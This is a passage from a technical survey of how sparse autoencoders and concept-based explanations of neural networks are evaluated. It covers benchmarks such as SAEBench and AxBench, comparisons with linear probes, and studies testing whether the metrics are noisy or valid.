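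The training uses interchange interventions, because a network trained only to match outputs could compute the right answer by another method. Researchers run the network on one input, but replace the activation of one component with its activation on a second input. They make the corresponding replacement in the program and train the network to produce the same output as the program.

This still leaves the components outside the intended circuit unchecked. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the network has one component that computes $3x+2$ and two others that contribute $x$ and $-x$. The extra contributions cancel, so the network passes every test that changes only the first component. But if we take the contribution $x$ from an input of 5 while the rest of the network processes an input of 1, the output changes from 5 to 9. The stricter training of Gupta and colleagues adds a penalty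 for such changes. For a component $V$ outside the circuit, with $b$ and $s$ the two inputs and $y_b$ the correct answer for $b$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from } s\big)$$

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which changes connections one at a time and measures the effect, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn what to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had identified by hand had not shown which of the two was better. But the new networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, so some gradient-based methods may do worse on this benchmark than they would on ordinary networks.

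The known circuits may also be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of exchanging them, some components outside the circuit also affected the output. They note that setting activations to zero is widely considered unreliable, but the result shows that the ground truth depends on the kind of intervention. They did not test SAEs, because each network performs a single task and has too few features for superposition.

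Later benchmarks for SAEs mostly accept less certainty about the answer and use working language models with labelled text.

### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Three of its eight measures are reconstruction, absorption and unlearning (removing knowledge about a subject). The other five test how well latents correspond to concepts and how well a dictionary keeps concepts apart.

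Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. For each concept, the benchmark selects the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier on those latents, and reports its accuracy on new texts. The 35 tasks include identifying the language of a document and identifying a person's profession from a biography. With $k=1$, a high score means that one latent closely matches the concept.

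Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted cue. For example, a probe trained to recognise professions may also rely on gender if the two are correlated in its training data. The benchmark sets a small number of gender-related latents, usually 20, to zero and measures how much better the probe then recognises professions. Removing 20 latents will help little if gender is spread over hundreds, and it will hurt the probe's accuracy if those 20 also carry information about professions.

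Targeted probe perturbation extends this to several classes. Researchers train one probe per class, remove the SAE latents most relevant to one class, and measure the accuracy of all the probes. The SAE scores well if removing the "nurse" latents sharply reduces the accuracy of the nurse probe but leaves the probes for other professions almost unchanged.

Automated interpretation, a version of the test that Cunningham and colleagues used, measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. Here, a language model uses the description to judge whether the latent fires on each of 14 texts, ten of them random and four drawn from texts on which it does fire. The score is the accuracy of these judgements, which makes low scores look better than they are. If the latent fires on none of the random texts, always answering "no" would score 71%.

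RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For instance, researchers copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. They use labelled examples to learn which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87.

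RAVEL measures the language model's own answers, whereas sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation measure the accuracy of classifiers that the researchers trained. An SAE can therefore score well on those three by separating gender from profession, even if the language model uses neither concept.

The benchmark also measures absorption differently. Chanin and colleagues counted a latent as absorbing "starts with S" only if removing it affected the model's spelling, which limited the test to earlier layers. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how much of the probe's direction for a letter comes from latents other than the main ones. This works in every layer and captures partial absorption, but it does not show that the absorbing latents affect the model's answer.

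On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures within the usual range of sparsity, although their reconstruction was slightly worse than some others'. They also separated concepts better as their dictionaries grew, while most other kinds of SAE got worse. Splitting probably explains the decline, because a concept spread over many narrow latents is harder to remove. But on Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

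The best sparsity also differs between measures. SAEs with more than 400 active latents, far above the usual 20 to 200, scored best on targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL, but not on spurious correlation removal, which is closely related to targeted probe perturbation. Different kinds of SAE scored almost the same on sparse probing. Chanin has since examined how reliable such measures are.

### Comparisons with probes

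Ranking SAEs against each other does not show whether any of them is better than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help people train probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising basketball players to judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

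Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore choose, for each task, the method with the best validation score from a set of methods, and then evaluate it on the test data. They compare the results with and without SAE probes in the set. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

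The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or unbalanced, since a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activations. However, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive. When they flipped up to half the training labels, SAE probes were no better than logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse.

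One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad, and English test data alone would not have revealed this.

Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum activation over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their later results as "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones.

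These results are evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers, but weaker evidence that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage over a linear probe, because the probe can already use any direction.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that SAEs did worse than linear probes on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that interpretability researchers should test their methods on objective tasks connected to safety goals instead of aiming for a complete understanding of a model.

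### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and at steering, which means making a model write about a concept. Its 500 concepts came from the published descriptions of SAE latents for two Gemma models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it. The test data also included misleading texts, which used a related word in another sense.

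For steering, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations while the model answered an ordinary instruction. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models.

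| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an economical form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
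| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs detected concepts less well than the best method mostly because of the latents' descriptions. Choosing the latent with labelled examples closed about 90% of that gap, so the dictionaries usually contained a latent that could detect the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

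The methods rank differently on steering than on detection. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any SAE latent, and choosing latents by detection performance did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed this result in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had given their own posts. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They used a version of F1 that gives false positives more weight for common tags, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. They also removed latents with little expected effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. Latents chosen this way steered almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

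This supports the view that poor descriptions had made SAEs look worse than they were. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test by keeping only the best-matching pairs of concept and latent, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts first and then tested a latent for each. The newer result therefore shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well, but not that they contain one for any concept a user might choose. Jørgensen and Hansen also consider prompting an unfair competitor, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters for studying what the latents represent, but not for someone who only wants to control the model.

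### Concepts that nobody has named

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) reply that all these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong use. To detect or steer a concept, a researcher must first name it, and can then collect examples and train a probe. SAEs are more promising when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for. For example, an auditor may want to find unexpected properties of an input that bias a model's decisions, or a medical researcher may want to find properties of a patient's records that predict an illness. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks with known concepts, while many recent successes come from discovery.

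Nobody can train a probe for a concept they have not thought of, but there are other ways to discover such concepts besides SAEs. A researcher can also cluster the data, ask a language model how two sets of texts differ, or train a classifier on the known outcome and look at what activates it. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of the last method, from a task of distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. One of the most useful SAE latents for the task fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. They then applied an ordinary classifier for the same task to 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so this simpler method could have led to the same discovery.

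A second example is more favourable to SAEs. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Three language models judged, by majority vote, that 25% of a sample of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also pointed to such errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. An SAE can also suggest several separate concepts behind an outcome, whereas a classifier combines them in one direction.

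Tests with known concepts are still relevant to discovering unknown ones. An SAE that misses the givers in the name task, or many of the pieces on a chessboard, will probably miss unknown concepts too. Discovery also depends on the descriptions of latents, because nobody has labelled examples of an unknown concept to help choose a better latent. The relevant detection score from *AxBench* is therefore closer to 0.695 than to 0.917. Wrong descriptions are a less serious problem than missed concepts, because a researcher can collect examples of a suggested concept and test it, as with the French living rooms, but nothing reveals a concept that the SAE has missed.

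A direct test of the argument would have people search for concepts known only to those scoring the search. For example, one group could train a language model to rely on several planted cues. Other groups would then look for the cues within a fixed time, some with an SAE and some with clustering, a language model or an ordinary classifier. The planted patterns in ECLAD's generated images already provide such ground truth for image networks. The score would have to include false leads as well as discoveries, because even if none of the 65,536 latents in a dictionary were related to an outcome, about 3,300 would pass a significance test at the 5% level.

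## Tests of the evaluation metrics themselves

Nobody knows the true features of a language model such as Gemma-2-2B, so most comparisons of SAEs rely on proxy metrics. For example, researchers measure how well a few latents predict a person's profession and treat a higher score as a sign of a better dictionary. Such a metric may vary so much between runs that a difference between two SAEs means nothing, or it may be stable but measure something other than quality. Researchers can test for both problems without knowing the true features if they have two explanations and know which is better, for example because they deliberately damaged one.

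### Reliability and validity

Psychologists use measurement theory to evaluate questionnaires, which measure traits that nobody can observe directly. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same methods to concept metrics, which have a similar problem. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures.

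To check reliability, Li and colleagues score the same concepts twice and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. They also split the text into $J$ subsets and compute Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of the concepts' scores on each subset with the variance $\sigma^2$ of the summed scores:

$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\Big(1-\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

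If the subsets agree about which concepts score highly, the variance of the summed score is much larger than the subsets' variances added together, and alpha is close to 1. Li and colleagues require at least 0.9 on both checks. For alpha this is less strict than it sounds, because alpha rises with the number of subsets. With their ten subsets and equal variances, it reaches 0.9 when the scores on any two subsets correlate at only 0.47.

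Four of the measures failed when tested on 200 units and SAE latents from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An automated interpretation score changed too much when repeated. Two measures based on word co-occurrence and one based on the gradient of the training loss were inconsistent across subsets.

To check validity, Li and colleagues compared the measures with three people's ratings of how easy each concept was to understand. The measure they recommend, which computes the similarity of the words that most activate a concept, had a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, and the automated score they had rejected had a correlation of 0.70. Random noise normally weakens a correlation, so averaging several runs of that score would probably have been better than discarding it.

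People cannot rate faithfulness this way because they don't see what drives the network, so Li and colleagues checked whether different measures of faithfulness agreed with each other. Each measure changes an activation along a concept's direction and records how the output changes. The average rank correlation between the measures was 0.47, or 0.40 without two pairs of nearly identical measures. One measure, which removes the concept and records the change in loss, had a correlation of 0.13 with another that takes a small step along the concept's direction and records the change in the predicted word's score. It had a higher correlation (0.27) with word similarity, which is a measure of readability. Two papers that both report "faithfulness" may therefore have measured quite different things.

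### Noise between runs

Chanin audited six of the measures in SAEBench. Chanin first ran each measure five times with different random seeds on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so any variation in the scores was noise.

The size of this noise determines how large a difference between two SAEs must be before it is meaningful. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. If $s$ were known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\,s\sqrt2$ in 5% of comparisons. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the larger factor 2.78 from the t-distribution:

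$$\Delta_{\min}=2.78\,\sqrt2\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

| Measure | Mean score | $s$ | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
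| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With ten latents removed, an SAE would need more than twice this SAE's score on targeted probe perturbation before a single comparison could show that it was better. Averaging over several runs helps. With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold becomes $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ also depends on $S$. This is about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. (Chanin's rounded figures of $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$ are lower than the formula gives.)

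These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring, but retraining the same SAE also changes its scores. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each and computed 34 scores at several points in training. The choice of SAE explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the scores. Four of these were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL and probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five. Most SAEBench scores therefore cannot distinguish the small design changes researchers usually want to compare.

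### Scores that fall during training

In the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Scores on sparse probing and automated interpretation improved as training proceeded. Targeted probe perturbation scores also improved when ten or fewer latents were removed, but they fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more were removed. Spurious correlation removal scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting, including the standard ten latents.

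A score that falls during training could still be measuring quality, though Chanin argues that it cannot. Training only improves reconstruction and sparsity, and absorption shows that these goals can favour worse latents. A stronger objection to targeted probe perturbation is that its score rises or falls on the same SAEs depending on how many latents it removes, so a user who doesn't know the right number to remove cannot tell which trend to believe.

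### Comparison with true quality

The third test uses SAEs whose quality is known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on activations from SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of three measures. In the artificial version of spurious correlation removal, one feature represents profession and another represents gender. The test excludes automated interpretation and RAVEL because they require real language.

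The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the MCC, which compares an SAE's directions with the true ones. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the other two measures removed 10, 100 or 500.

| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
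| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation for rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The last row is a control. These SAEs have too few latents to represent the rare features, so scores for those features should not depend on quality. Yet targeted probe perturbation tracked quality better on the rare features than on the features the SAEs could represent.

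Spurious correlation removal with ten latents ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric otherwise appears to work at that setting. Chanin had given this dictionary the true directions and the exact strength of each feature, so researchers who optimised the score could move away from the correct dictionary. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature. Removing ten then also removes latents for other features, perhaps including the one that the classifier should use. Removing 500 would do more damage, which would fit the correlation of −0.64.

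Sparse probing can identify a poor SAE but not the best of several good ones. With 16 latents and single features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probe also learns its own firing thresholds, so it does not penalise a latent that often fires weakly by mistake.

Chanin repeated the test on three variations of the synthetic data and found that the correlation for spurious correlation removal with ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Sparse probing had a correlation of 0.00 on one variation, which Chanin attributes to an unusual relation between sparsity and MCC there. A similar explanation might apply to the −0.10. The results for the 35 SAEs and the perfect dictionary are much stronger evidence.

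Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation at all, and considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable measure. Kantamneni and colleagues had used the same datasets to show that SAEs offer little advantage over ordinary classifiers. The two findings are compatible, because a test can rank SAEs correctly even if a simpler method outperforms all of them.

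### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested metrics by preventing SAEs from learning. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

- **Frozen decoder:** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when each latent should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
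- **Frozen encoder:** Random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions.

If a metric measures what an SAE has learned, the restricted SAEs should score much worse. Yet they scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. These figures come from different restricted SAEs, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

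| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted SAE matched the trained one on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The trained SAE thus usually ranks first on these metrics, but often by a small margin.

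An edit that changed nothing would get an editing score of 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact. In layer 12, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above this baseline, while the trained SAE scored 0.22 above it. In layer 19, all the SAEs, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the small gaps between them don't show that random parts are good enough.

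One objection is that the restricted SAEs still learn their remaining parts. An SAE with a frozen decoder can learn to fire on real concepts, and sparse probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents fire. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so a latent that fires on dogs might write the direction for apostrophes. A second control used random weights throughout.

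| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on the larger collection | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

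The frozen decoder's firing patterns were learned, so its good probing scores are not evidence that probing rewards random features. When everything was random, all six scores fell. For automated interpretation, 0.694 is about the score for always answering "no".

Korznikov and colleagues have a partial answer for the soft-frozen decoder. They calculate a probability of less than $10^{-315}$ that a given direction lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions, so the latents cannot align with the true features. But partial alignment may be enough. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction (because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$), whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

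Raising the required similarity to 0.95 tests this explanation by reducing the highest possible alignment from 0.6 to about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The freedom to move the directions therefore explains only part of the result, although the encoder could still learn in both cases.

The frozen encoder is the fairest test of automated interpretation because it randomises what each latent responds to. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so automated interpretation does detect random firing patterns.

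Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs, and recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE. This is good advice even if the objection is right, because a score of 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing that an SAE with nearly random directions can reach 0.87.

### Altered labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores used to judge descriptions of single units, including SAE latents. They write 18 metrics from 19 studies as functions of two lists, the unit's activations on a set of inputs and the labels for whether the concept is present in each input. If a description is correct, altering the labels should lower the score. Their missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates too narrow a description, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. Their extra-labels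 test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which imitates too broad a description. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each test.

Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 100,000 inputs, and a unit fires on exactly those 100:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
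| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

(Precision and recall have their usual meanings here; the paper swaps the two terms.) Accuracy barely changes because almost all inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. AUC fails one of the two tests for a similar reason, and which one it fails depends on whether the labels are used to predict the firing or the firing to predict the labels. These failures mostly disappear when a concept is common, but SAE training makes latents fire rarely. Five metrics passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories and got nearly the same results.

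The choice of inputs matters as much as the metric's formula. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for over 99% of units when the inputs were sampled at random, but for only 60% when half of the inputs were drawn from those that activated the unit most. An overly broad description makes its mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the second sample contains too few of those.

Automated interpretation has a similar design. SAEBench takes four of its 14 texts from those on which the latent fires, and Korznikov and colleagues take 50 of 100. Suppose a latent fires on all texts about dogs and no others, and its description is "animals". Texts about dogs make up 1% of all texts, and another 4% mention other animals. In a sample of 100, the description correctly predicts whether the latent fires for all 50 dog texts and about 48 of the other 50, an accuracy of 98%. Yet the latent fires on only a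 fifth of all texts that mention animals. High scores for restricted SAEs may therefore partly reflect descriptions that are too broad.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, such as the output unit for one class. They used each metric to score every unit against many descriptions and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, probably because most of the wrong descriptions were unrelated to the unit's concept rather than too narrow. Identifying the right concept in a list is therefore much easier than detecting a slightly wrong description.

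### Explanations in a known order of faithfulness

An explanation of a prediction also states how important each concept is. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test measures of faithfulness on three explanations of an image classifier. The classifier's last layer computes each class score by multiplying the activation $a$ by a vector of weights $f_i$. Apart from a constant, this equals

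$$y_i=\|f_i\|\Big(\frac{f_i}{\|f_i\|}\cdot a\Big)$$

The first explanation uses $f_i/\|f_i\|$ as the concept's direction and $\|f_i\|$ as its importance, so it is perfect by construction. The second keeps the directions but has random importances, and the third is entirely random. A good measure should give them progressively worse scores.

To measure faithfulness, researchers need a rule for computing the network's output from the explanation. The measure published with ICE rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it to the original last layer. The one published with ConceptSHAP trains an extra network with a million parameters to rebuild the activation. Kumar and Ahuja propose a simpler measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which multiplies each concept's value $z_{ik}$ by its importance $\alpha_{ik}$ and adds up the results:

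$$\hat y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{ik}z_{ik},\qquad \mathrm{error}=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are the class probabilities that follow from the true and the computed scores. The error is the share of probability that ends up on the wrong classes, averaged over all pictures. SURF also reports the average error in the scores.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
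|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's measure, same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's measure, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF's rule, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, error in probabilities | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

By ConceptSHAP's measure, the random explanation was by far the most faithful. With a different training loss, the measure gave about 6% in all three cases, so the result depends heavily on how the extra network is trained. ICE's measure detected random directions but not random importances, because it does not use importances. The same is true of the fidelity error of Kůr and colleagues, which also compares outputs after rebuilding the activation. Agreement on the top class is a poor measure too, since it stayed at 97.5% with random importances even though the probabilities were mostly wrong.

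Only SURF passed, but the test favours it because SURF's rule has the same form as the last layer, from which Kumar and Ahuja took the perfect explanation. A low SURF error also does not show that the concepts are right, since both explanations in the earlier zebra example would have an error of zero.

Kumar and Ahuja exclude deletion tests from the comparison. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and that it can create activations no real picture produces, on which a nonlinear network behaves unpredictably. The second argument is weak for concepts deleted just before the last layer, the only place SURF applies, because that layer is linear.

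Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error in probabilities, at 0.20. ICE had an error of 0.63, even though its explanations gave the right top class for 98.9% of pictures. They say the large errors arise partly because most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from pictures of that class. The concepts then work badly on other pictures, where the explanation should give the class a low score.

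### Where the checks agree and disagree

Many of these failures happen for the same reason, which is that a metric cannot detect errors in a part of the explanation it does not use. Sparse probing does not use the latents' directions, ICE's measure does not use the importances, and precision does not use the inputs on which a unit does not activate. Researchers can often predict such failures from a metric's formula, but they need experiments to find out whether the metric is noisy or its score falls as the dictionary improves.

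No measure in SAEBench passed every check that researchers applied to it:

| Measure | Noise between runs | Trend during training | True quality | Shuffled directions | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Low | Rises | Mostly good correlation | Not detected | Usually slightly worse |
| Automated interpretation | Low | Rises | Not tested | Not detected | Much worse only with a frozen encoder |
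| RAVEL | Low | Rises | Not tested | Detected | Soft-frozen decoder about as good |
| Spurious correlation removal | Moderate | Often falls | Depends on the setting | Detected | Not tested |
| Targeted probe perturbation | High | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Possibly detected | Not tested |

Shuffling the directions ranks the metrics in almost the opposite order to comparing them with true quality. Someone who relied on shuffling alone would keep spurious correlation removal and reject sparse probing. The result for targeted probe perturbation is doubtful because its fall from 0.046 to 0.004 is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.029 between runs on the trained SAE.

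A metric may also pass with one random baseline but fail with another. The neighbourhood metric that favoured an untrained SAE in the tests by Klotz and colleagues did give random activations a lower score.

Li and colleagues rejected automated interpretation as unreliable, while Chanin found that it had little noise. These findings appear to contradict each other, but the studies used somewhat different methods and measured different kinds of reliability. Li and colleagues compared the scores of individual concepts, while Chanin compared averages over 1,000 latents, in which random errors largely cancel. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents repeatedly, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors are independent, a single latent's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.002 × √1000 = 0.06, or nearly one of the 14 texts. Automated interpretation can therefore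 be stable enough to compare whole dictionaries but too noisy to decide which of two latents has the better description.
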